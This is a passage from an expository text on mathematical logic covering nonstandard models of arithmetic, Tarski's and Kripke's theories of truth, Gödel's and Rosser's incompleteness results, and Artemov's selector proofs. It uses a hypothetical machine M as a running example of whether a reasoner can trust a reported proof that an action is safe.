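The completeness theorem is compatible with Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorems because "complete" has two meanings. A system of rules is complete if it can derive everything that any given set of axioms entails. A theory is complete if, for every sentence φ of its language, it proves φ or proves ¬φ. First-order logic has complete rules, but PA, if consistent, is not a complete theory.

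PA's two axioms for addition are a small example of how both can hold. They neither prove nor refute 1 ≠ 0, which is true in N and false in the structure with one object. The axioms entail neither 1 ≠ 0 nor its negation, so the lack of a proof either way is not a gap in the rules. Similarly, if PA leaves a sentence undecided, then by the completeness theorem the sentence is true in some model of PA and false in another. At least one of these models differs from N.

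### A number greater than 0, 1, 2 and so on

We can construct a model of PA that differs from N even if we don't know any undecided sentence. The construction uses the compactness theorem, by which a set of sentences has a model if every finite subset of it has one. Compactness follows from completeness. If the whole set had no model, there would be a proof of a contradiction from it. That proof would have finitely many lines, so it would use only finitely many sentences from the set. Since the rules are sound, those sentences would have no model either.

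Now let x > y abbreviate ∃z (x = y + S(z)), and add a new name c to the language of arithmetic. Consider the axioms of PA together with the infinitely many sentences

c > 0, c > 1, c > 2, c > 3, …

Any finite part of this set contains only finitely many of the new sentences. If the largest number mentioned in them is a million, then N is a model of that part, with c standing for a million and one. By compactness, the whole set has a model, in which all the axioms of PA are true and c stands for an object greater than 0, 1, 2 and every other natural number. Logicians call such a structure a nonstandard model of arithmetic. Thoralf Skolem constructed the first ones in the early 1930s.

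The object c has every property that PA proves all numbers have. It has a next number, it is either even or odd, and we can double or square it. Since PA proves that every number except zero has a predecessor, there are also c − 1, c − 2 and so on forever, without ever reaching an ordinary number.

Induction does not rule this out, because PA has induction axioms only for properties that a formula of PA can express, and no formula holds of exactly the ordinary numbers in this model. If one did, its induction axiom would be false in the model, since zero is ordinary and the next number after an ordinary number is ordinary, but not every number in the model is ordinary. All the induction axioms are true in the model, so there can be no such formula.

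Even adding every first-order sentence of arithmetic that is true in N to PA's axioms would not rule out nonstandard models. The same construction works with the set of all these true sentences in place of PA, and it produces a nonstandard model in which exactly the same sentences are true as in N. The related Löwenheim–Skolem theorem shows that PA has models of every infinite size.

### Soundness in which structure?

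Every consistent theory has a model, and because the rules are sound, all its theorems are true in that model. So claiming that T's theorems are true in some structure is only claiming that T is consistent. M needs more than consistency from T. Suppose T proves that a certain program will stop after some number of steps. If T's theorems are true in N, the program will stop. If they are true only in nonstandard models, the "number of steps" may be an object like c, in which case the program will run for ever even though T is consistent. A claim that T is sound therefore has to refer to a particular structure. For statements about programs, that structure is N, and for SAFE it must also include the real button.

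Yet M cannot specify N with its axioms, since any first-order axioms that are true in N are also true in nonstandard models. A theorem that Stanley Tennenbaum presented in 1959 lets M describe N uniquely, but only if M can already use the notion of an ordinary finite number, which is what it was trying to specify. The theorem states that if we label the objects of a countable nonstandard model of PA with ordinary numbers, no program can compute either the model's addition or its multiplication on those labels. M could therefore say that it means the countable model of PA in which a program can add. This description fits only N if a program must stop after an ordinary finite number of steps to count as computing a sum. If M writes that condition down in first-order axioms, those axioms also have nonstandard models.

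Second-order logic avoids nonstandard models by adding variables that range over all sets of objects in the domain. A single induction axiom can then cover every set of numbers, including the set of ordinary numbers, which does not contain c. As a result, all models of the second-order axioms have the same structure as N. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no system of rules that a program can check is both sound and complete for this logic, and compactness also fails. Quine thought that second-order logic was set theory, not logic. If M adopted second-order axioms, they would describe the right structure, but M would still have to reason from them by checkable rules, and no sound system of such rules can prove everything the axioms entail.

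## Why a language cannot define its own truth

To repeat the engineer's argument about T, M would need a formula True(x) in T's own language that holds of a sentence's code number exactly when the sentence is true. The liar paradox suggests that this will cause trouble, because the sentence "this sentence is not true" is true if and only if it is not true. Arithmetic has no word for "this" and its sentences are about numbers, but numbers can encode sentences, and for any formula True(x) we can construct an arithmetical sentence provably equivalent to the claim that its own code number does not satisfy True(x).

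### Turning formulas into numbers

Gödel numbering assigns a number to each string of symbols. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* first gives each symbol a number of its own. The symbol 0 gets 1, the equals sign gets 5, ¬ gets 9 and the first variable, here x, gets 11. The choice is arbitrary, as long as it stays fixed. To encode a string, we take the prime numbers 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, raise each to the power of the corresponding symbol's number, and multiply the results. The formula 0 = 0 consists of the symbols numbered 1, 5 and 1, so its code is

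2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430.

Under this coding, ⌜0 = 0⌝ is a name for 2430. We can recover the formula from the number because every number greater than 1 is a product of primes in only one way. Some numbers encode nothing, such as 14, which is 2 × 7 and so skips the primes 3 and 5. A program can tell which numbers encode formulas. Since a proof is a list of formulas, a similar method encodes proofs.

Operations on strings now become operations on numbers. Putting ¬ in front of 0 = 0 gives the symbol numbers 9, 1, 5 and 1, with the code 2⁹ × 3¹ × 5⁵ × 7¹ = 33,600,000. So the arithmetical function for negation maps 2430, the code of 0 = 0, to 33,600,000. The proof below uses the function for substitution. Its inputs are the code of a formula with one free variable and a number n, and its output is the code of the sentence formed by replacing the variable with the numeral for n. For example, the formula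 x = 0 has the code 2¹¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2,488,320. Substituting 0 for x gives 0 = 0, so the function maps 2,488,320 and 0 to 2430.

PA has a formula for every function that a program can compute, and a program can compute substitution. Let Sub(x, y, z) be the formula that holds when z is the code of the formula we get by putting the numeral for y into the formula with code x. For any particular x and y, PA proves that Sub(x, y, z) holds for the correct z and for no other number.

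### A sentence about its own code

Nothing prevents us from substituting a formula's own code into it. Doing this to x = 0 gives the false sentence that 2,488,320 equals 0. In English, the corresponding operation is to put a phrase after its own quotation, a device that Quine made famous. Applied to the phrase "has three words", it gives the true sentence "'has three words' has three words". A more interesting case is:

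*"Gives a twenty-word sentence when it follows its own quotation" gives a twenty-word sentence when it follows its own quotation.*

Counting the words confirms that this sentence is true. It describes how to construct a sentence, and anyone who follows the instructions ends up with the original sentence. It therefore refers to itself without using the words "this sentence".

The diagonal lemma is the arithmetical version. It states that for any formula F(x) of T's language whose only free variable is x, there is a sentence D such that

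T ⊢ D ↔ F(⌜D⌝).

The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* constructs D explicitly:

1. Let B(x) be the formula ∃y (Sub(x, x, y) ∧ F(y)). It holds of the code of a formula if substituting that code into the formula gives a sentence whose code satisfies F.
2. B(x) is itself a formula with one free variable, so it has a code. Call this number k.
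3. Let D be B(k), the result of substituting k into B(x). Written out, D is ∃y (Sub(k, k, y) ∧ F(y)).
4. Let m be the code of D. Since D is the result of substituting k into the formula with code k, the substitution function takes k and k to m. This is a fact about particular numbers, so T proves that Sub(k, k, y) holds if and only if y = m.
5. T therefore proves that D is equivalent to ∃y (y = m ∧ F(y)), which is equivalent to F(m). But m is ⌜D⌝, so T proves D ↔ F(⌜D⌝).

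In the English example, B(x) corresponds to the phrase, k to its quotation and D to the whole sentence.

The construction isn't circular, because k is fixed before we write D down. D contains the numeral for k, not the numeral for its own code m. It couldn't contain the numeral for m, because that numeral has more than m symbols and the code of a string is always larger than the number of symbols in it.

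Suppose F(x) is ∃y (x = y + y), which expresses that x is even. Every code in this system is a multiple of 2, so ⌜D⌝ is even, and D is true and provable. The lemma guarantees only that T proves D and F(⌜D⌝) equivalent, not that they have the same meaning. D is often described as saying of itself that it is even, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns can mislead.

### The liar in arithmetic

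Now let True(x) be any formula of T's language with one free variable. Applying the diagonal lemma to ¬True(x) gives a sentence L, the liar sentence, for which T proves

L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝).

If True(x) expressed truth, T should also prove the T-sentence for L, which is

True(⌜L⌝) ↔ L.

Together these imply L ↔ ¬L, a contradiction. The argument uses nothing about True(x) except that it is a formula of T's language, so it refutes every candidate definition and produces a sentence on which each one fails. For example, if we define truth as "provable in T", L is the sentence Gödel used for his incompleteness theorem.

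This result is Tarski's theorem, which has two versions. In the syntactic version, if T is consistent and contains PA, then T's language has no formula for which T proves every T-sentence of that language. In the semantic version, no formula of arithmetic holds in N of exactly the codes of the arithmetical sentences that are true in N. The semantic version follows because PA proves L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝), so this equivalence is true in N. True(x) therefore fails to define truth in N, since it does not hold of L's code if L is true and does hold of it if L is false.

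The semantic version rules out even a formula of arithmetic that picks out the truths without any theory being able to prove that it does. The syntactic version also covers consistent theories with false axioms, and theories that add True as a new, undefined symbol. Adding this symbol to PA along with the T-sentences for PA's original language was harmless. But if we also add the T-sentences for sentences that contain the new symbol, we include the T-sentence for L, and the theory becomes inconsistent. Weakening T's axioms would not help M much, because the diagonal lemma needs only a small part of PA and no induction.

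Gödel found a version of the theorem before Tarski published it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was trying in 1930 to prove the consistency of a stronger theory by arithmetical means and needed a notion of truth. He ran into the liar paradox and concluded that arithmetic cannot define arithmetical truth. But arithmetic can define provability in PA, so the provable sentences differ from the true ones. If everything provable is true, some truths are unprovable, although this argument doesn't identify one. Many philosophers around Gödel in Vienna distrusted the notion of truth, so he worked out a proof of incompleteness that doesn't use it.

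Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, considers it hopeless to try to avoid the contradiction by banning sentences that refer to themselves. He points out that we can give the name "Jack" to the string of words "Jack is short", which then becomes a meaningful and true sentence about itself. A ban would be even harder to justify in arithmetic, because L is built from the same symbols and follows the same grammar as any other sentence.

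### Truth for part of a language

Tarski's theorem allows a richer language to define truth for a poorer one. Set theory can define truth in N, since it can quantify over the infinite relations that the definition of satisfaction requires. This gives a formula TrueN(x) that holds only of codes of arithmetical sentences. The diagonal lemma also applies to set theory, so there is a sentence L′ that set theory proves equivalent to ¬TrueN(⌜L′⌝). But L′ is a sentence of set theory, not of arithmetic, so TrueN(x) doesn't hold of its code. L′ is therefore true, and no contradiction follows, because TrueN(x) only has to satisfy the T-sentences for arithmetical sentences.

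The same method defines truth in any structure whose domain is a set, as Diagonal Argument's blog post *Topics in Nonstandard Arithmetic 7* (2020) explains. The method does not define truth for the language of set theory under its intended interpretation, because the variables then range over all sets, and there is no set of all sets.

PA can also define truth for part of its own language. Logicians classify arithmetical formulas by their quantifiers. A bounded quantifier, such as "for some x less than 3", requires only a finite search. A Σ₁ formula is a block of unbounded "there is" quantifiers in front of a formula whose quantifiers are all bounded. A Σ₂ formula has a block of "there is" quantifiers, then a block of "for every" quantifiers, then a formula with only bounded quantifiers, and so on, with one more alternating block at each level. For each n, there is a formula SatΣₙ(x) such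 that

PA ⊢ φ ↔ SatΣₙ(⌜φ⌝)

for every Σₙ sentence φ. These formulas are called partial truth predicates.

To see how they work, take the sentence "for some x less than 3, there is a y less than x with y + y = x". We can evaluate it by drawing a tree with a branch for each value of x:

- For x = 0, no y is less than x, so this branch is false.
- For x = 1, the only candidate is y = 0, and 0 + 0 is not 1.
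- For x = 2, the candidates are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 is 2, so this branch is true.

One branch is true, so the sentence is true. The tree is finite, so a single number can encode it together with the truth values on its branches. PA can therefore define a sentence with only bounded quantifiers as true if some number encodes a correctly evaluated tree for it with "true" at the top. A Σ₁ sentence is true if some numbers, substituted for the variables in its first block, make the rest true, and the definition can express this using "there is" quantifiers. Each higher level uses the definition from the level below in the same way.

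Most of the work is in defining truth at the lowest level, for formulas whose quantifiers are all bounded. Diagonal Argument reports that Richard Kaye's textbook takes nineteen pages to reach that definition, and then a quarter of a page to define truth for all the higher levels.

The formula SatΣₙ(x) gains a block of quantifiers each time n increases by one, so no single formula in the sequence covers all the levels. Tarski's theorem shows that no other formula of arithmetic does either. The liar sentence for SatΣₙ(x) causes no contradiction because it is too complex to be Σₙ. M can therefore state in a single sentence of arithmetic that every provable Σ₅ sentence is true, but this does not settle whether M can prove it.

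### Tarski's hierarchy

Repeating the step from a poorer language to a richer one produces Tarski's hierarchy of languages. It starts with a language L₀, such as the language of arithmetic, that has no truth predicate for its own sentences. L₁ has a predicate True₁ that applies to the sentences of L₀, L₂ has a predicate True₂ that applies to the sentences of L₁, and so on. None of these truth predicates applies to sentences that contain it, so no language in the hierarchy can use its truth predicate to form its own liar sentence.

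Kripke raised several objections to the hierarchy as an account of the ordinary word "true". English has one word "true", not a sequence of them with subscripts. Even if speakers attach the subscripts tacitly, they often don't know which one they would need. In Kripke's example, from the Watergate scandal, John Dean, Nixon's former counsel, says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same about everything Dean says about Watergate. Each means to include the other's remark. In the hierarchy, at most one of them can succeed, because a statement can attribute falsehood only to statements at lower levels. Yet if Dean has said at least one other thing about Watergate that is true, Nixon's remark is plainly false. If everything else Nixon has said about Watergate is also false, Dean's remark is true.

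The same problem would arise if two machines were each meant to endorse everything the other concludes, including the other's endorsement. Under Tarski's scheme, one machine has to use a higher-level truth predicate than the other.

Kripke also shows that we can't always recognise a paradoxical statement by its form. Suppose Jones makes the ordinary remark that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false. Suppose also that Nixon has asserted that everything Jones says about Watergate is true, and that Nixon's other assertions about Watergate are evenly divided between true and false. Jones's remark is then paradoxical, provided that everything else he has said about Watergate is true. No rule of grammar could exclude such cases without also excluding harmless uses of the same words.

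### Kripke's construction

Kripke proposed a language with a single truth predicate that applies to its own sentences but leaves some of them without a truth value. At the first stage, True(x) is undefined for every sentence, but we can still evaluate sentences that do not contain it, such as 1 + 1 = 2. At the second stage, True(x) holds of the sentences that were true at the first and fails of those that were false, so we can evaluate more sentences, including True(⌜1 + 1 = 2⌝). At the third stage, we can evaluate sentences about the truth of those, and so on. The rules for "or", "not" and the other logical words allow for gaps. For example, "φ or ψ" is true as soon as one part is true, even if the other has no value. Under these rules, a sentence with a value keeps it at every later stage. After all the finite stages, we collect the results and continue. Since the stock of sentences is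 limited, we eventually reach a stage that adds nothing new, which Kripke calls a fixed point. There, True(⌜φ⌝) is true if φ is true, false if φ is false, and without a value if φ has none. The liar sentence L never receives a value, because it could get one only after True(⌜L⌝) did, and True(⌜L⌝) only after L did.

The sentence "this sentence is true" also gets no value from this process, but we could stipulate at the start that it is true, or that it is false, and still reach a fixed point. The liar sentence has no value in any fixed point, which is Kripke's definition of a paradoxical sentence.

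The construction is consistent with Tarski's theorem, which is about classical languages, where a predicate either holds or fails of each object. In Kripke's language, True(x) neither holds nor fails of the code of L, and the T-sentence for L has no truth value. Even "L or not L" has none. A variant of the construction makes all the theorems of classical logic true, including "L or not L", but L and its negation still have no value. Speranski (2017) writes that a truth predicate of this kind over arithmetic is "somehow doomed to be partial", at least if no sentence is both true and false.

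We can make Kripke's predicate classical by declaring it false of every sentence without a value, but it then no longer expresses truth for the language that contains it. Since L has no value, the new predicate is false of L, which makes ¬True(⌜L⌝) true. L is equivalent to ¬True(⌜L⌝), so L is now true as well, even though the predicate is false of it. Kripke notes that a definition of truth for this altered language would again have to come from a metalanguage.

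Even with the gaps left in place, Kripke's construction still needs a metalanguage. From outside it, we can see that L is not true, but the sentence that would express this in Kripke's language, ¬True(⌜L⌝), has no truth value. Kripke also carried out the construction in set theory, not in the language he was constructing. He doubted that a universal language, able to express everything, is possible, and wrote that the "ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" remains.

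### How M can state that it trusts itself

The engineer's principle, as a single sentence about T, would be

∀x (Provable(x) → True(x)),

where Provable(x) expresses that some number encodes a proof in T of the sentence with code x. M's language has the formula Provable(x), because a program can check proofs. By Tarski's theorem, it has no formula True(x) that satisfies all the T-sentences for T's language. A consistent theory with an added truth symbol and axioms for it, an approach that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* surveys, has the same limit for its enlarged language.

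M therefore has to express its trust through the soundness schema, which needs no truth predicate. The instance for SAFE is

Provable(⌜SAFE⌝) → SAFE.

M can write down any number of instances, but it has no sentence that uses a full truth predicate to assert them all at once.

When a message is about one sentence, the schema is enough to state the step that M needs. If the assistant sends the code of a sentence and reports that the sentence is provable, M can decode the number, write out the sentence and formulate its instance of the schema. Messages about infinitely many sentences are harder. Suppose the assistant proves that every sentence produced by a certain program is provable in T, and the program produces infinitely many. No finite number of instances covers them all. If all the sentences are arithmetical and Σₙ for some fixed n, M can use a partial truth predicate to state that they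 are all true. But if their quantifier complexity increases without limit, M may be unable to state this in its own language.

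## Provability inside arithmetic and Gödel's two theorems

M can write down the step it needs, Provable(⌜SAFE⌝) → SAFE. Whether it can prove that step, or even the weaker claim that T is consistent, depends on how arithmetic expresses provability.

### A formula for provability

A program can check a proposed proof in finitely many steps by going through its lines. PA therefore has a formula Proof(p, x) expressing that the number p encodes a proof of the formula with code x. For any particular p and x, writing out the calculation gives a PA proof of either Proof(p, x) or its negation.

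Provable(x) is the formula ∃p Proof(p, x), and □φ is short for Provable(⌜φ⌝). □φ is a claim about the number ⌜φ⌝, so it mentions φ and does not use it, even though the box is written directly in front of φ.

The quantifier ∃p has no bound, so checking whether □φ is true means searching for a proof of φ, and the search never stops if there is none. If φ is a theorem, the search finds a number that codes a proof, and T can use that number to prove □φ. If φ is not a theorem, no stage of the search amounts to a proof of ¬□φ. This is true of Σ₁ sentences in general, of which □φ is one. T proves every true Σ₁ sentence, because a finite search finds the numbers that make it true, but T may fail to refute a false one.

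### The derivability conditions

The proof of Gödel's second theorem uses only the diagonal lemma and three facts about □. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* credits these three facts to Löb, who replaced a more complicated list that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had published in 1939.

- D1: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. When φ has a proof, some particular number p encodes it. T can carry out the check on p, which gives Proof(p, ⌜φ⌝), and □φ follows. The six-line proof of 1 + 1 = 2, with the omitted logic filled in, leads in this way to a proof of □(1 + 1 = 2).
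- D2: T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ, we can write one after the other and add ψ as a last line by modus ponens. On code numbers this is a simple calculation, and T proves that the result always passes the check.
- D3: T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. The reasoning for D1 is a recipe that turns any proof of φ into a proof of □φ. T can prove, using induction, that the recipe always works. The recipe also works for every other Σ₁ sentence σ, so T ⊢ σ → □σ.

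D1 applies only to sentences that T proves. It does not mean that T proves φ → □φ for every φ, and none of the three conditions allows the inference from □φ to φ.

### The first theorem, by way of truth

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem states that T leaves some sentence undecided, neither proving nor refuting it. For a sound theory in the language of arithmetic, this follows from the argument Gödel found in 1930. Arithmetic can define provability but not truth, so some true sentence φ is not a theorem. T doesn't prove ¬φ either, because ¬φ is false. But this proof assumes soundness, which is much stronger than consistency, and it doesn't construct an undecided sentence.

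### Gödel's sentence and Rosser's

Gödel's own proof constructs an example. Applying the diagonal lemma to ¬Provable(x) gives a sentence G, the Gödel sentence of T, for which

T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G.

If T proves G, then by D1 it proves □G. But it also proves ¬□G, which is equivalent to G, so T is inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, it does not prove G. In that case G is true in N, since G is equivalent to the claim that no number encodes a proof of G.

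Consistency alone isn't enough to show that T doesn't prove ¬G. Suppose T does prove ¬G, and therefore also □G, the statement that some number encodes a proof of G. If T is consistent, no number encodes such a proof, and T proves this for 0, 1, 2 and every other particular number. These theorems can't all be true of the natural numbers, but this isn't a contradiction in T, because no finite proof can use all the infinitely many refutations.

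Gödel excluded this case with an extra assumption, ω-consistency. A theory is ω-consistent if it never proves ∃x A(x) while also proving ¬A(n) for each number n. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is enough to make the weaker assumption that T proves no false Σ₁ sentence.

In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser showed that consistency alone is enough if we change the sentence. Call p a Rosser proof of φ if p encodes a proof of φ and no smaller number encodes a proof of ¬φ. Write □ᴿφ for the formula which expresses that φ has a Rosser proof. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence R with T ⊢ R ↔ ¬□ᴿR. Now assume that T is consistent:

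- Suppose T proves R, and p encodes the proof. No number below p encodes a proof of ¬R, and T can confirm this because there are only finitely many numbers to check. So T proves □ᴿR, and therefore ¬R, which contradicts its consistency.
- Suppose T proves ¬R, and q encodes the proof. Then T also proves □ᴿR, according to which some p encodes a proof of R with no proof of ¬R below it. This p cannot be greater than q. But T can check every number up to q and prove that none of them encodes a proof of R, which again contradicts its consistency.

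The comparison with q gives T a finite list of numbers to check, where Gödel's sentence left an infinite one.

### The second theorem

Con(T) is the sentence ¬□(0 = 1). Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent, T does not prove Con(T). Gödel published only an outline of the proof. Feferman recounts in *My route to arithmetization* that the first detailed version appeared in Hilbert and Bernays's 1939 book and covered only PA.

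The idea is that T can reproduce the argument that a consistent theory doesn't prove G:

1. T ⊢ □G → □□G, by D3.
2. T ⊢ □(G → ¬□G), by D1, because T proves G → ¬□G.
3. T ⊢ □G → □¬□G, from line 2 by D2.
4. T ⊢ □G → □(0 = 1). By lines 1 and 3, if G is provable, then so are both □G and ¬□G. Since 0 = 1 follows from these two together, D1 and D2 make it provable too.
5. T ⊢ Con(T) → ¬□G, which is line 4 turned round.
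6. T ⊢ Con(T) → G, because G is equivalent to ¬□G.

If T proved Con(T), it would prove G by line 6, and a theory that proves its own Gödel sentence is inconsistent.

Since T refutes 0 = 1, Con(T) is equivalent to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, which is an instance of the soundness schema. By Gödel's second theorem, M cannot prove this instance, but the theorem does not settle whether M can prove □SAFE → SAFE.

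An inconsistent theory proves everything, and T can prove this, so T proves ¬□φ → Con(T) for every φ. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent T therefore never proves of any sentence that it is unprovable. When the assistant reports a proof of SAFE, M cannot even conclude that there is no proof of ¬SAFE.

A different theory can still prove Con(T). For example, ZF proves Con(PA) by showing that N is a model of PA, and Gerhard Gentzen proved it in 1936 using a form of induction that goes beyond PA.

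### A consistent theory with a false axiom about proofs

Let U be the theory PA + ¬Con(PA), which adds to PA the axiom that some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from PA's axioms. Assume that PA is consistent. If U were inconsistent, PA would refute the new axiom and so prove Con(PA), which the second theorem rules out. So U is consistent, but its new axiom is false in N, because no natural number encodes such a proof.

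By the completeness theorem, U has a model, in which some object c satisfies Proof(c, ⌜0 = 1⌝). For each ordinary number n, PA proves that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1, so c must be a nonstandard number. Inside the model, c encodes a list of lines that ends with 0 = 1, and each line is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. But some feature of this list, such as the number of lines or the length of a formula, is nonstandard, so nobody could write the list out.

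U also shows why Gödel needed the extra assumption of ω-consistency. U is consistent but not ω-consistent, because it proves that a number with a certain property exists and also proves that each particular number lacks it. Since every proof in PA is also a proof in U, U proves its own inconsistency, ¬Con(U). It therefore proves that everything is provable in U, including its own Gödel sentence, and so refutes that sentence. It still leaves its Rosser sentence undecided.

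Now suppose M's designers give it the axioms of U, along with its vocabulary for the button. M would believe that a program searching through 0, 1, 2 and so on for a proof of 0 = 1 from PA will eventually stop, when in fact it runs for ever. No observation would correct this mistake, because M can calculate that the program is still running after a billion steps, or any other particular number, and still consistently believe that it will stop later.

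M would also believe that both SAFE and ¬SAFE are provable from its own axioms. This is harmless under the original restriction, because M needs a proof of SAFE itself. But the looser rule also lets M press the button after proving that a proof of SAFE exists, and in U it can prove this immediately, whatever the button does.

U's errors are limited in kind. Consider a sentence stating that every number passes some finite check, for example that a controller program never opens a certain valve at any step. Logicians call this a Π₁ sentence. If U proved a false one, some number would be a counterexample, U could verify the counterexample by calculation, and U would be inconsistent. So U's Π₁ theorems are all true, as are those of any consistent theory containing PA. T can carry out this reasoning about itself, using the strengthened form of D3, and thereby prove

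Con(T) → (□π → π)

for every Π₁ sentence π. If M could prove Con(T), it could therefore trust an unseen proof that the valve never opens. M loses this as well, although consistency is all it would need.

### Other ways to write that a theory is consistent

The second theorem is about one particular sentence, Con(T). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether Con(T) really expresses the consistency of T, and whether some provable sentence might express it too. Provable "consistency sentences" are easy to make. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, gives a crude example in which a sentence counts as provable* if it is provable and is not 0 = 1. If T is consistent, the provable* sentences are exactly the provable ones. T proves at once that 0 = 1 is not provable*, but only because the definition excludes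 it, so M learns nothing about T from the proof.

If T is consistent, it proves ¬□ᴿ(0 = 1), where □ᴿ is Rosser's formula. T proves 0 ≠ 1, and some number q encodes the proof. A Rosser proof of 0 = 1 would need a code no greater than q, and T can check all those numbers. □ᴿ still satisfies D1, so it must violate D2 or D3, since otherwise the proof of the second theorem would apply to it. Rosser's formula also doesn't fit the assistant's message, which reports an ordinary proof of SAFE. To turn that into a Rosser proof, M would have to establish that no smaller number encodes a proof of ¬SAFE. The designers could build an assistant that checks for this, but M would still have to infer SAFE from □ᴿSAFE.

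In *Arithmetization of metamathematics in a general setting* (1960), Solomon Feferman kept the ordinary rules of proof but changed the description of the axioms. He put PA's axioms in a list and counted an item as an axiom only if it was consistent with everything before it. If PA is consistent, every item qualifies, so the new description picks out exactly the old axioms. PA can prove separately for each axiom that it qualifies, because PA proves the consistency of every finite set of its own axioms. PA also proves that the axioms, described this way, are consistent, because any proof of a contradiction would use finitely many of them, and the last of these on the list would not have qualified.

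Under Feferman's description, we can no longer recognise an axiom by its form, because we would have to know that a set of sentences never leads to a contradiction. Feferman offered the construction as a cautionary example. He also proved that the second theorem holds whenever the description of the axioms is Σ₁. The natural description is Σ₁ when a program lists the axioms, and M's assistant uses such a program. To apply Feferman's description to the assistant's message, M would have to prove that every axiom the assistant might use also satisfies that description, and from this M could derive Con(PA).

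Even a more convenient formula could not give M the whole soundness schema. Let P(x) be any formula that satisfies D1, so that T proves P(⌜φ⌝) whenever it proves φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D with T ⊢ D ↔ ¬P(⌜D⌝). Suppose T also proves P(⌜D⌝) → D. Then D follows both from P(⌜D⌝) and from its negation, so T proves D. T therefore proves P(⌜D⌝) by D1 and ¬P(⌜D⌝) by the equivalence, so T is inconsistent. This argument applies to Rosser's and Feferman's formulas as well as the ordinary □. The designers can choose a formula for which M proves "consistency", but M cannot use that result to trust every unseen proof.

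Dan Willard's *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) studies weaker systems of arithmetic with an axiom that asserts a limited form of their own consistency. Adding such an axiom to PA would produce an inconsistent theory, by the second theorem. Willard's theories can avoid this because they can express x × y = z but don't prove that such a z exists for every x and y. In an efficient coding, joining two proofs roughly multiplies their code numbers, so the usual argument for D2 doesn't work without that theorem.

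There is little room to strengthen these theories. Willard cites results by Pavel Pudlák, Robert Solovay and others showing that even natural theories far weaker than PA cannot prove their own consistency when "proof" has its ordinary meaning. An M built on one of Willard's theories would lose much of the arithmetic it needs to reason about programs. It would gain a statement of its own consistency, but that does not in general let it infer SAFE from "SAFE is provable".

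### Artemov's selector proofs

Artemov (2019), in *The Provability of Consistency*, accepts Gödel's theorem but rejects the usual conclusion that PA cannot prove its own consistency. In the 1920s Hilbert had set out to prove mathematics consistent by elementary means, and for him consistency was a claim about finite lists of formulas. Every such list has an ordinary number as its code. The quantifier in Con(PA), however, also ranges over objects like c in nonstandard models, and Artemov argues that PA fails to prove Con(PA) only because its language cannot exclude them. He therefore replaces Con(PA) with a schema of infinitely many sentences:

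0 does not encode a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not encode a proof of 0 = 1, 2 does not encode a proof of 0 = 1, …

PA proves each of these sentences by calculation. Those proofs alone are no evidence of consistency, as Grobner points out, since an inconsistent theory would prove all the sentences too. Artemov asks for what he calls a selector proof, which consists of a program that turns each number n into a proof in PA of the sentence about n, and a single proof in PA that the program always succeeds.

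His program uses partial truth predicates. Given a proof d, it does the following:

1. It finds a level n such that every formula in d is Σₙ.
2. It builds a proof in PA that each line of d satisfies the truth predicate for Σₙ formulas, since the axioms do and the rules preserve this.
3. It adds a proof that 0 = 1 does not satisfy the predicate, so 0 = 1 is not a line of d.

This is the engineer's argument for soundness, applied to one proof at a time. It doesn't give a proof of Con(PA), because n depends on d and no single partial truth predicate covers every proof. *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov 2026) cites a lemma by Gadsby that PA would prove Con(PA) if all the proofs that a selector produces used only some fixed finite set of PA's axioms. So Gödel's theorem rules out only selector proofs of that restricted kind.

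Artemov also has a good precedent in ordinary mathematics. Complete induction is the principle that if a formula holds of a number whenever it holds of all smaller numbers, then it holds of every number. Textbooks prove it for an arbitrary formula by ordinary induction. PA cannot express the principle for all formulas in a single sentence, yet nobody calls it unprovable in PA.

The most awkward objection is that a much simpler program also meets the formal definition. Given n, it checks whether n encodes a proof of 0 = 1. If not, it writes out the calculation. If so, it derives the required sentence from the contradiction. PA proves that this program always succeeds, and Grobner proves the corresponding result for a wide range of theories without assuming that they are consistent. Artemov dismisses this selector as a fake because it gives no reason why n is not a proof of a contradiction.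 He admits that he has no formal criterion for telling genuine selectors from fakes, but replies that logicians use the same kind of informal judgement when they reject Rosser's formula as a statement of consistency. This is a fair reply to a logician, but it is less useful to M, which can check a formal proof but would need some other way to recognise that the selector is genuine.

Grobner extends the construction with genuine checks to every theory in the language of arithmetic that contains PA and has axioms a program can recognise, including U. So U has a selector proof of its own consistency, even though it also proves ¬Con(U). Artemov could welcome this, since U really is consistent. But an agent reasoning in U could work through the selector proof and still believe that the search for a proof of 0 = 1 will succeed.

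Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently observed in 2019 that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), or of any theory stronger than that. PA does have selector proofs of consistency for certain theories slightly stronger than PA.

Artemov's results don't remove the barrier that M faces, though he claims that they remove a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying AI. For each particular number p, PA proves that if p encodes a proof of SAFE, then SAFE. Artemov calls this explicit reflection. M can use it whenever it has p, but then it can also just read the proof. From the assistant's message, M learns only that some such p exists. M can reason that, whatever p is, PA proves both "if p encodes a proof of SAFE, then SAFE" and "p encodes a proof of SAFE", so PA proves SAFE. But this conclusion is □SAFE, which M already knew from the message.

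## Löb's theorem

Gödel's second theorem leaves open whether M can prove □SAFE → SAFE. Löb's theorem settles this for every instance of the soundness schema. Löb proved it to answer a question that Leon Henkin published in 1952. Halbach and Visser describe the question as almost whimsical in *The Henkin Sentence*.

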